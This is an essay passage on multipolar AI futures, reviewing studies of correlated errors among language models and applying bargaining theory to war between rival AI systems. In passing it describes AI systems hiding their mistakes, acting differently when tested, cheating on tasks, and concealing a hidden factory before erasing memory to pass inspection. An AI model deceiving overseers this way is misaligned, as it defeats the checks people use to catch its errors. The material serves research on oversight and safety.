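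Separate systems can also reveal mistakes by making different choices. If one AI approves a medicine that does slow harm and four others do not, doctors can compare patients who took it with patients who didn't. If a single AI gave the medicine to everybody, there would be no untreated patients for comparison. It could withhold it from some patients, as medical trials do now, but it would have to suspect a problem first, whereas rivals making different choices would provide the comparison even if none of them suspected a problem.

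### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The points above apply only to mistakes that somebody can learn from afterward. Nobody could learn from an engineered virus that killed everyone, or from a misaligned system that disabled all the others. Some lesser mistakes are also hard to correct. A government that gives an AI control of its weapons may be unable to regain that control, and nobody can recover a weapon design once it has spread to thousands of computers.

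Several systems would make more mistakes in total than one would. Suppose that a single AI would make one serious mistake per decade, and that half of such mistakes would be beyond repair. Five separate AIs, each equally prone to error, would make five per decade, so they would be safer only if less than a tenth of their mistakes were beyond repair. That seems achievable where each system's reach is limited, as in farming or local law, because a mistake would harm only one part of the world, but not for an engineered virus, which spreads the same way whoever releases it.

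Second chances also run out. If each serious mistake had a 2 per cent chance of being final, the chance of surviving fifty of them would be about 36 per cent. If people and AIs learned enough from each mistake to cut the risk from the next by a tenth, the chance would be about 82 per cent, and further mistakes would barely reduce it. The value of a second chance therefore depends heavily on whether anybody learns from the first mistake, and they may not, even when everyone survives. A system with the wrong goals will hide what it did if it can. A company whose AI nearly caused a disaster may keep quiet to avoid embarrassment, or because the details would help its competitors, in which case four other companies learn nothing from it.

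It would be sensible to let the systems act separately where mistakes are reversible, so that they can find out what works, but to require every system's consent for a short list of irreversible actions, just as the Swedish trains moved only when both programs agreed. If some proposals were hard for every system to judge, as in the earlier example, five systems would let through one in 200 fatal proposals rather than one in 100,000. The rule would not protect against a system that acted without asking, or against a danger that nobody had listed.

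## How far today's AI systems make the same mistakes

Requiring every system to consent to an irreversible action protects only against mistakes that the systems do not all share. Nobody can yet measure how often superintelligent systems would share mistakes, but researchers have measured how often recent language models do. Models from rival companies usually fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. How much more often depends on the test and on how much shared failure the researchers expect by chance.

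### What the figures measure

Two models can look nearly identical on one measure of similarity and unrelated on another. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and it makes any two accurate models look alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models with 90 per cent accuracy will both be right on 81 per cent of questions even if their mistakes are statistically independent. They will both be wrong on another 1 per cent, so their raw agreement is 82 per cent.

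A better measure removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

agreement beyond chance = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

This measure is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always succeed and fail together. The following example uses two models that each get 10 out of 100 questions wrong.

| | Both wrong on | Raw agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
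| Independent errors | 1 question | 82% | 0 |
| Half of each model's errors shared | 5 questions | 90% | 0.44 |
| Identical errors | 10 questions | 100% | 1 |

Forecasts need a different measure, because a forecast of 70 per cent is neither right nor wrong. Its signed error is the forecast minus the outcome, so −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it doesn't. The correlation between two forecasters' signed errors shows whether their forecasts tend to be too high or too low on the same questions. But a high correlation does not prove that they think alike. Suppose two people each toss a coin to choose between forecasts of 40 and 60 per cent, for events that happen half the time. Their errors have a correlation of 0.96 because neither knows anything about the events, so both forecasts are far too low whenever an event happens and far too high whenever it doesn't.

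### Choosing the same wrong answer

The largest study is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used two public collections of multiple-choice results, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time in the first collection and 60 per cent in the second. If they had picked at random among the wrong answers, they would have agreed about 13 and 33 per cent of the time.

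Good exam questions include tempting wrong answers, so two students who had never met would often choose the same one. Agreeing more often than random picking would predict is therefore weak evidence that two models are alike. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

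Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped beyond chance. This matters for oversight because people will rely most on AI checkers when the AI being checked is too good for people to correct.

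### Forecasting real events

For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The pairwise correlations between their signed errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some noise, and contrasts them with human forecasters, whose errors typically had correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research.

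As the coin-tossers show, part of such a correlation comes from the models' uncertainty about the outcome. But all three also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is evidence of a common bias. Many of the questions were settled before the models were trained, so the training data could have included the answers. Spiro flagged the 27 per cent of questions on which all three were extremely confident and correct. Leaving these out raised the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78, so leaked answers do not explain it.

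Spiro then looked for the same bias in people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the Metaculus crowd moved towards what the models would have said. But it was also moving towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, the models' remaining influence was too small to distinguish from zero. This is weak evidence that the models don't pass their bias on to people, because the test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The Metaculus crowd also forecasts far better than these models did, so it had little reason to copy them.

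A comparison across five subjects, a very small sample, suggests that the models learned these biases from people's writing rather than the other way around. People's errors in those subjects already resembled the models' errors before ChatGPT was released, with a correlation of 0.87, but the resemblance disappeared afterwards.

### Newer models in larger groups

The models in Spiro's study are old by the standards of late 2026, but later studies with newer models and larger groups have found much the same. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts a correlation r among k voters into a number of independent votes:

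effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For Kohli's panel this gives about 2.2 independent votes. As the panel grows, the figure approaches 1/r, so even a thousand such models would be equivalent to no more than about 2.6. By the same formula, Spiro's three forecasters are equivalent to 1.2. When Kohli's nine judges all agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never all be wrong together.

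Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people, and chose many sentences on which people disagree. Some of the models' shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. But people's answers amounted to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same kinds of question, so ambiguity probably doesn't fully explain the shared errors.

Measuring correlations between pairs of systems can still miss how often they all fail together, which is the worst case. Three systems could each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. If their errors are fully independent, all three fail together 12.5 per cent of the time. But if either exactly one system fails or all three do, with the four possibilities equally likely, all three fail together 25 per cent of the time, even though every pair is still uncorrelated.

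Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted the problems that every model got wrong, using 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. An estimate based on the correlations between pairs of models was about 2.1 per cent, and the gap widened as Chen added models. Seventeen is a small number, and a few of those problems might have wrong answer keys, which would make every model appear to fail. All 18 models tested on 63 hard programming problems failed the same five.

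Whether all models fail the same question also depends on its format. In a multiple-choice science test, at least one of 52 models answered each of the 130 questions correctly. Chen then removed the options from 79 of the questions and asked for written answers, and every model failed the same ten. With four options, at least one of 52 models will probably pick the right answer by luck. Real-world decisions rarely come with a list of options, so the written version is the better guide to them.

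Mixing models from different companies reduces shared errors only slightly, if at all. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false claims, reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one reading method, errors had an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9 per cent against 9.8, and with a second method it was higher, at 8.9 per cent against 8.4. Correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors. The rest depend on how accurate each model is, so replacing a good model with a less similar but worse one can easily do harm.

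Choosing models that differ from one another can slightly reduce a team's errors if accuracy stays the same. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the chat responses of 38 models from 20 providers by compressing them in pairs, because texts with more shared structure take less space when compressed together. Models whose responses had less in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Teams of five chosen for dissimilar responses gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally able teams. Tieman and Markou think the gain is modest partly because today's models vary so little.

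None of these studies includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the leading models of November 2026.

### Whether the questions are to blame

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that these studies mostly show that some questions are hard. They used the two collections of test results that Kim and colleagues drew on. (Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.) They estimated each question's difficulty as well as each model's ability, then measured how much agreement these did not explain. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

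Their second experiment complicates this result. Researchers can tell that a question is hard only by seeing that many models get it wrong, so if all the models are alike, their shared blind spots look like hard questions. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost uncorrelated. As they added models from other companies, which could answer some of the questions that OpenAI's models missed, OpenAI's models looked more and more alike. In the larger collection, which had 451 mostly open-weight models, they found two clusters that corresponded more closely to who had built the models than to what the models were good at. They conclude that the models in this collection really are somewhat alike, and that the smaller collection cannot settle the matter.

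Some apparent patterns in models' errors have mundane causes. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the strongest pattern across 24 models, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, and that this pattern depended on one small model.

For a committee of AIs, the dispute matters less than it seems. Eckhardt and Lee's model already counts uneven difficulty as a cause of joint failure, and a vote goes wrong whether the question is hard for every possible mind or only for minds trained in the usual way. The remedies differ, however. A system built very differently could catch mistakes that come from the usual training, but only greater ability or new evidence would help with questions that are hard for every mind.

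### Why the models resemble one another

The errors of two models from the same company are only somewhat more alike than those of two models from different companies. In Chen's main tests, the average error correlation was 0.53 within a company and 0.46 between companies on one set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on another. Most of the similarity therefore seems to come from the questions or from things the whole industry shares.

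The most obvious reason for AI systems to make the same mistakes is shared training data. All the leading developers train on much of the public internet, so common falsehoods there, and gaps in what it covers, affect every model. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) proved that a developer with only one dataset cannot, in general, train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. Suppose that one person in a thousand has some rare condition. A random sample of 1,000 people has about a 37 per cent chance of including nobody with the condition, and no model trained on such a sample can learn to recognise it. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent takes a sample of about 4,600 people.

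When a failure comes from chance events in training, such as the random numbers a model starts from, each extra model trained with fresh randomness can make joint failure much rarer. Cohen and colleagues also discuss dividing the data so that each model learns from its own part. This makes each model a little weaker, but their errors are independent. A competitive AI company has little reason to do this, because it would have to give up data that its rivals use.

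Similar training methods further narrow the range of answers that models give. After learning from text, a model usually goes through a second stage in which developers reward the answers that people prefer. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, found that models' outputs vary much less than their training data. For example, a model may write only favourable reviews of a book that divided readers. According to Kim and colleagues' account of this work, the narrowing was worse in models that had been through the second stage. Goel and colleagues likewise found that the tendency of more capable models to make similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. An unusual internal design did not seem to be enough to remove this tendency.

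Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, a practice called distillation. A model trained on another model's answers tends to learn its mistakes too. In early 2025 OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Tieman and Markou suggest that distillation may be one reason today's models are so alike.

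If Chinese developers learn as much from American models as Kokotajlo believes, an American and a Chinese system might be much less independent than their governments' rivalry suggests, and could have the same blind spots even if they were enemies. But none of the studies above separates the effect of distillation from that of common data, so the size of distillation's effect is a guess.

Shared hardware and software could cause a different kind of joint failure. Most developers train on chips from Nvidia or Google and use the same few free software libraries. In 1994 a flaw in Intel's Pentium chip made it give slightly wrong answers to certain divisions, whatever program was running. A similar flaw today, or a security hole in a common library, could affect several companies' models at once. Question-and-answer tests would probably not reveal such a weakness until something triggered it.

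Finally, people and ideas move between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and nearly all leading language models descend from a design that Google researchers published in 2017. The companies also compete on the same public tests. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that the leaderboards for these tests steer everyone towards the same goal, because a high score brings investment, staff and customers. Builders can also make the same mistakes without any contact, as Knight and Leveson found with students who wrote their programs separately.

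### Where the models differ

Today's models do not all make the same decisions. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 models on six prediction tasks of the kind that might decide someone's prospects, and found that few people were rejected by every model. Kim and colleagues found that shared rejection was more common in a simulation of hiring, where 20 firms each screened applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About a fifth of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms' decisions had been independent. But all the firms were filling the same job, so some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

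Models' mistakes can differ enough to be useful in principle. On Chen's multiple-choice science questions, the best model was right 85 per cent of the time, but on every question at least one model was right. It is hard to know which model to believe, however. Chen trained several programs to pick the best model for each question in another set, and they did hardly better than always using the strongest model. Majority votes among three models were on average less accurate than the best of the three, because two weaker models often outvoted a stronger one.

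Models that score about the same on tests can also perform differently on practical work. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's index, but when Hong graded their attempts at Epoch's own tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent.

However, different failure rates do not show that failures are independent. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two models with error rates of 10 and 5 per cent. If their errors are independent, both fail on 0.5 per cent of cases, but if the better model fails only where the worse one does, both fail on 5 per cent.

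The same is true of bad conduct. Suppose one AI agent cheats on 1 per cent of its tasks and another on 60 per cent. If some tasks tempt every agent more than others, and the first agent cheats only on the most tempting ones, the second might cheat on every task where the first did. The correlation between the two would still be only about 0.08, the highest possible value for rates so far apart, and a careless reader would take it for independence. Researchers would have to compare the agents task by task to find out whether they cheat on the same ones.

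### Whether superintelligent systems would err more alike

The trend in today's models suggests that rival superintelligent systems would make similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. A plausible reason is that as systems improve, they stop making the careless errors that differ from one system to another, but still get problems wrong when the available evidence misleads everyone. Systems that design their own successors might strengthen the trend, particularly if every company's AI reads the same research and finds the same best method.

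Joint failures could become rarer even as AI systems' mistakes become more similar, because each system would make fewer mistakes. If two systems each err 10 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.3, both err on 3.7 per cent of cases. If each improves until it errs only 1 per cent of the time, but the correlation rises to 0.8, both err on 0.8 per cent. People would be safer overall, but the second system would lose most of its value as a check, because it would catch only 20 per cent of the first one's mistakes instead of 63 per cent.

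The remaining mistakes would also be harder to find. Gorbett and colleagues devised a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They ask two models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, they have certainly made a common mistake. But the method misses any pair of models that consistently give the same wrong answer, and a more capable system would presumably contradict itself less. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) warns that when models agree on a wrong answer, the group's failure looks just like successful confirmation. It recommends treating unanimity on unfamiliar questions as a possible warning sign.

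Rival systems might instead become less alike, because several causes of today's similarity may not last. A system that had learned everything it could from human writing would have to run its own experiments to learn more, and rivals would run different experiments and keep the results secret. Hostile powers might also stop exchanging staff, papers and software. After twenty years of managing different countries, two systems that began with nearly the same training could know very different things.

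Differences between AI systems may also have benefits. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that varied groups solve hard problems better than uniform ones because they keep pursuing unpopular ideas. For decades most doctors believed that stomach acid caused ulcers, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept looking and eventually showed that bacteria were responsible. A thousand copies of one well-informed AI might all have read the 1954 study and dropped the idea.

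Superintelligent systems might notice this and deliberately pursue different ideas. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that today's language models were much better than people at choosing the same option as one another but much worse at choosing different ones, even though they reasoned correctly about what the game required. More capable systems could well learn to choose differently, but rivals would also need a reason to. A system competing for customers or territory gains little from pursuing a less promising idea to give the group more variety.

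The case for greater similarity seems stronger for the years just after a hand-off, when most of the systems' knowledge would still come from the same human record. People and AIs would also have the least experience then in spotting mistakes that every system makes. The case for divergence becomes stronger the longer the systems learn separately, but by then their goals might have diverged too.

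## Why AI systems that know war is costly might still fight

Rival AI systems with different goals could quarrel over the same chips, land and energy, but that doesn't explain why they would go to war, since war destroys part of what the winner hopes to get. Political scientists have long puzzled over why states fight despite such losses. Some of their explanations depend on pride or stupidity, which a superintelligence might not have, but others apply to any agent that weighs its options. All this is theory, because no superintelligent systems exist. In the closest experiments, researchers have put today's language models in imaginary crises.

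### A better deal than war

In the earlier example, two AIs gained by dividing 100 units instead of fighting over them. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) sets out the standard model behind this example, applied to states. In Fearon's version, each side bears its own losses from fighting. Suppose that A would win the whole of a prize worth 1 with probability 0.6, B would win it with probability 0.4, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war.

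Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If p is A's chance of winning, the range runs from p minus A's costs to p plus B's costs, so its width is the sum of the two sides' costs. Making A stronger moves the range in A's favour but does not remove it, so even very unequal rivals have a deal that both prefer to war.

The costs of war are measured as fractions of the prize, so the same damage counts for less when the prize is larger, and the range of deals both sides prefer to war narrows. If the world's factories were the whole prize, a war that wrecked a tenth of them would destroy a tenth of the prize. If the winner also got the rest of the solar system, the same damage would be a tiny fraction of the prize, and the range would be very narrow. Superintelligent systems might well compete for stakes that large, and a narrow range is easier to miss when bargaining.

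An explanation of war must therefore show why the two sides missed a deal that both would have preferred. Fearon finds two explanations convincing. Each side may have secrets and a motive to misrepresent them, or there may be nobody who can enforce the promises they make. He considers a third explanation, that the stakes cannot be divided, logically possible but less convincing.

### Secrets and bluffs

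The two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose A thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning and B thinks it has a 0.6 chance. If war would cost each side 0.1 of what is at stake, A will refuse any share below 0.7 and B any share below 0.5, so no split can satisfy both. This happens whenever the two estimates add up to more than 1 plus the combined costs of war.

Two AI systems that disagree about their chances of winning a war cannot both be right, so they could share what they know and agree on one estimate. But each also wants a good deal, so it has a reason to exaggerate its strength or hide its plans. In 1904 Russian leaders felt almost certain of beating Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its untested army had improved. It could not expect Russia to take its word for this,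 and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

A can also misjudge how much war would cost B. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the cost would be 0.3 and a 40 per cent chance that it would be only 0.1. If A demands 0.7, B will give way in either case. If A demands 0.9, B will give way only if its costs are high, but on average A gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. A therefore does better by demanding 0.9 and accepting a 40 per cent risk of war. Asking B about its costs wouldn't help, since B would call them low whatever the truth. In July 1914 the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" by the time Russia warned that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. A state can make such a warning believable by doing something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but that brings war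 closer.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a conflict between people and AIs of roughly human ability. Goldstein thinks the two sides would be unusually likely to disagree about their odds of winning, and several of his reasons apply equally to a conflict between two AIs. Nobody knows how to convert test scores into a chance of victory, the weapons would be new, there would be no earlier wars to learn from, and trained networks are hard to interpret. His other reasons depend on the difference between people and machines, so they should matter less between two AIs. For example, people might refuse to believe that an AI could beat them, or might not know how a weapon designed for use against humans would affect an AI.

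Rival AIs might also agree more easily because they think alike. Today's models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. That makes them worse at checking one another's work, but two systems that read the evidence in the same way should reach similar estimates of who would win. Their estimates would still differ if each system tended to overrate its own chances.

Secrets are harder to deal with than differences in reasoning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its computers. This is the Japanese problem again. If B has a hidden way into A's systems, B's chance of winning is higher than A thinks, but B cannot prove it without showing A which weakness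 to fix.

### Looking inside a rival

Advanced AIs might be able to share what a secret implies without revealing the secret itself. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton suggests that each side could make a copy of itself and let the two copies inspect each other, then report back only what the originals need to reach a bargain. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) In the example, B's copy would show A's copy the vulnerability, the copies would agree that A's chance of winning was 0.5 rather than 0.8, and A would learn the new figure but not where the vulnerability was. Clifton argues that agents who can do this reliably, and can bind themselves not to misuse what they learn, always have a peaceful outcome available.

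The procedure requires a computer that both sides trust, proof that each copy is faithful, and the ability to understand a mind as complex as one's own. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, doubts that understanding such a mind will be easy. Biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of a small worm but, after years of work, mostly cannot explain how they produce its behaviour. The comparison is a little unfair, since the map shows which neurons connect but not how strongly, whereas an AI with an exact copy of its rival could run it and watch. But the copy might behave differently when watched. Some of today's models can often tell when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at both.

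Inspecting an AI's mind could also miss preparations it has made elsewhere. Leskelä mentions an AI that secretly changes something in its surroundings, then rebuilds itself to be perfectly readable. If it had started a hidden factory and then erased its memory of doing so, its rival would find only honest intentions.

Leskelä therefore considers help from third parties. The rivals could jointly build a far more capable system whose only job was to judge whether each of them meant what it said. If they all watched its construction, none could easily bias it. But it would have to keep growing as they grew, and it might use more resources than the deals it made possible were worth. Chains of trust would take fewer resources. If A and B share much of their design, and B and C have a long history together, B can vouch for each to the other.

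Clifton gives three reasons why capable AIs might still fail to reveal what they know. An AI that spends time making itself transparent could fall behind rivals that don't. AIs may learn to start wars before they learn to inspect each other. A very complex civilisation's willingness to fight may have no short description, so others could discover it only by running a simulation that takes a lot of computing power. The first two reasons matter most in the early years, when AIs would have powerful weapons and little experience of one another.

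Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders saw an opponent stand firm and lowered their estimate of their own chances of winning, though fully rational leaders would often have done so. He takes this as a sign that limited reasoning may cause more disagreement about strength than secrets do. That is more hopeful for superintelligent systems, whose reasoning should be less limited.

### A rival that is growing stronger

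Suppose now that neither side has any secrets, and both know that A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 next year. If war costs each side 0.1 of the prize, war next year would be worth 0.8 to A. A would accept no less in peace, so B could expect at most 0.2. War today is worth 0.3 to B, so if they are going to divide the prize next year, B does better by attacking now.

Both would prefer to war a peace that gave B 0.35 permanently. A would promise this today, but it would have no reason to keep its word next year, which makes this a commitment problem. Fearon stresses that B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once A was stronger, and that B needn't expect A ever to attack it.

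A can sometimes prevent this by paying B in advance. Suppose the prize is an income of 1 a year, and war would bring B 0.3 a year. Instead, A gives B all of the first year's income and 0.2 a year after that. By the end of the eighth year, B will have received 2.4, the same as it would have got from war. From the ninth year on, war would have brought it more in total. The further ahead B looks, the more reason it has to fight, and a machine that expected to exist for millions of years might look very far ahead.

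The speed of the change also matters, since a sudden shift in power is more dangerous than a gradual one. Suppose B values each year's income at 95 per cent of the previous year's, and A always takes as much as it can without provoking war. War today is then worth six years of the whole income to B. If A's chance of winning jumps to 0.9 within a year, B will get nothing afterwards, so to avoid war A would have to hand over six years' income in a single year, which it may not have. If A's chance instead rises by 0.03 a year for ten years, A can keep the peace by giving B 0.87 of the income in the first year and gradually less after that, down to 0.60 in the tenth. Goldstein cites a later paper by Fearon for the general point that rational agents may be able to bargain their way through a continuous shift in power.

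AI could shift the balance of power very suddenly. Goldstein lists steady gains from more data and computing power, unexpected jumps in ability as models grow, and AIs that improve themselves. In his analysis, all of these strengthen AIs relative to people, whose abilities stay much the same. But rival AIs could improve together, which would hardly change their chances against each other. When leading companies overtake one another every few weeks, as they did in late 2026, a company that has just fallen behind can expect to lead again. It would have a reason to attack only if it believed the next jump might be the last one that mattered.

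A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies the argument to states and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before any state builds superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues are less sure. They expect politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for some time, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. But they think either might take the risk if the other's AIs were clearly improving themselves very quickly. A superintelligence would have less reason to dismiss the danger, so complacency would do less to prevent war between rival AIs than between governments.

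A could also give up some of its new strength, since a growing power may be better off staying weaker than being attacked. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, a state that took new territory sometimes let its rivals make matching gains. An AI could give its rivals chips or let them read its research. Limits on how fast each system may improve, such as those in Plan A, serve the same purpose by restricting gains in strength before they happen.

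Some prizes are hard to trade because they are themselves a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to extract more, and the two countries fought a war that neither wanted. AIs would have the same fear about giving up chips. But Fearon found that this causes war only if even the smallest possible transfer would greatly change the odds of winning, and AIs could trade chips a thousand at a time. Goldstein's example of a right to self-improvement is a harder case, because nobody can say in advance how much power a limited amount of it would bring.

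### Striking first

A deal can also fail because the side that attacks first gains an advantage. In the original example, suppose that A's chance of winning is 0.65 if it strikes first and 0.55 if B does. A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55, and B will keep it only if A gets no more than 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.65. The bargaining range is now half as wide. If the chances were 0.7 and 0.5, it would shrink to a single point, and if they were 0.8 and 0.4, at least one side would do better by attacking, however they divided the prize.

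Fear of later punishment often makes rivals keep their agreements, but it fails if the first strike can eliminate the victim. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. He doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused wars between states by themselves, and thinks they mainly make other problems worse by narrowing the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. A first strike that eliminates the victim is easier to imagine between AIs that could disable each other within minutes.

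The calculation would change if the victim of an attack could still hit back. In a more recent essay, which Rendall and colleagues cite, Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues answer that a state that mistakenly feared being disarmed could still be quick to fire in a crisis.

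### Stakes that do not divide

Rival AIs might fight over something they can't divide, such as command of the missiles or the design of the next generation of systems. There may then be no split that both sides prefer to war. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, since rivals can pay one another, link the dispute to another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently divided construction contracts by lottery to avoid fighting over them.

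A lottery that gave A the prize with probability 0.6 would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so each would gain 0.1 compared with war. But if B loses the draw, it gets nothing, while war is still worth 0.3 to it, so it will accept the result only if something binds it to. Powell (2006) concludes that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. If he is right, AIs that could bind themselves would not need to fight over them.

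### Promises that machines could keep

Computer scientists have shown how readable programs can make promises binding. Suppose A and B must each decide whether to disarm. Each would most like to stay armed while the other disarms, but both would rather see both sides disarm than both stay armed. Each hands the decision to a program that can read the other's program, and A submits this rule: disarm if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise stay armed. If B submits the same rule, both disarm. If B changes even one line in order to stay armed, the programs no longer match and A stays armed too, so B gains nothing by cheating.

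Clifton cites a more general result. If both sides know all the relevant facts, can make such conditional commitments and can draw lots together, they can secure any efficient outcome that gives each side more than it could guarantee itself alone. That would solve the problem of the rising power, because A could bind itself today to give B 0.35 next year.

Trained AI systems are much messier than these programs. Two independently trained networks would never be identical, so each would have to judge whether the other was trustworthy instead of checking that it was a copy. Each would also need proof that the program it had read was the one controlling the weapons. Leskelä suspects that people may be better at honesty than separately trained AIs, because evolution adapted us to live together.

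Simpler devices already exist. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, a 2023 workshop paper, points to cryptographic systems that coordinate trading programs even when the programs have strong financial reasons to cheat. Such a system can hold a deposit and release it only if both sides keep their word. If A would gain 0.15 by breaking its promise, a deposit of 0.2 is enough to deter it. But no deposit is large enough if breaking the promise would let A take everything, including the computers that enforce the contract.

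The ability to bind oneself also makes threats more credible. Leskelä argues that promises will usually have the advantage, because proving that a commitment is real takes effort from both sides, and the recipient of a promise will gladly examine the proof while the target of a threat can refuse to. The exceptions are threats backed by crude devices that anyone can understand, such as a doomsday machine. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union apparently built something close to one, a system that could retaliate with little human involvement, but it told hardly anyone, so the system lost much of its deterrent value.

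Clifton warns that if AIs became slightly better at making credible commitments, some might make threats more often, and the harm from the threats they carried out could outweigh the benefit of better treaties.

### Commitment races

Even if both sides could commit perfectly, they would face a problem that Fearon's two main explanations do not cover. In the original example, they still have to choose one point between 0.5 and 0.7, and whichever commits first can claim most of the range. If A visibly binds itself to accept nothing below 0.68, B will take 0.32, because war would give it only 0.3.

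B can do the same. Suppose each side can either bind itself to taking nearly the whole range or stay flexible. If both stay flexible, they split at 0.6. If only B commits, A gets 0.52. If both commit, their demands are incompatible and they fight, which leaves A with 0.5. Let q be the chance that B stays flexible. A does better by committing if

0.68 × q + 0.5 × (1 − q) > 0.6 × q + 0.52 × (1 − q)

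which is true for any q above 0.2. The sum is the same for B. So each will bind itself unless it is at least 80 per cent sure that the other already has, and if both reason this way at the same moment, they will have committed themselves to a war that neither wanted.

Kokotajlo (2019) named this danger in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. He is concerned with agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether their present options result from earlier bullying. Such agents give in to anyone who commits first, which rewards committing as early as possible. The reward is greatest when an agent knows least. An AI might even avoid finding out what its rival has done, because knowing of a commitment would give it a reason to yield instead of making its own. If the AIs can predict each other, the race can begin before either acts, because one can yield to a demand it only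 expects.

An AI able to run the world may still lack the skill to avoid costly conflict, although some researchers expect it to have that skill. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that developers train and test AI mostly on problems that do not react to what the AI does, whereas rivals do. They imagine an evening in 2027 when reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users and the restaurants' systems overbook in response, leaving fully booked restaurants half empty. More capable systems might only reach such results faster. An early AI, or the people directing it, could also make a foolish commitment that its more capable successors inherit.

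### Making clashes rarer and less harmful

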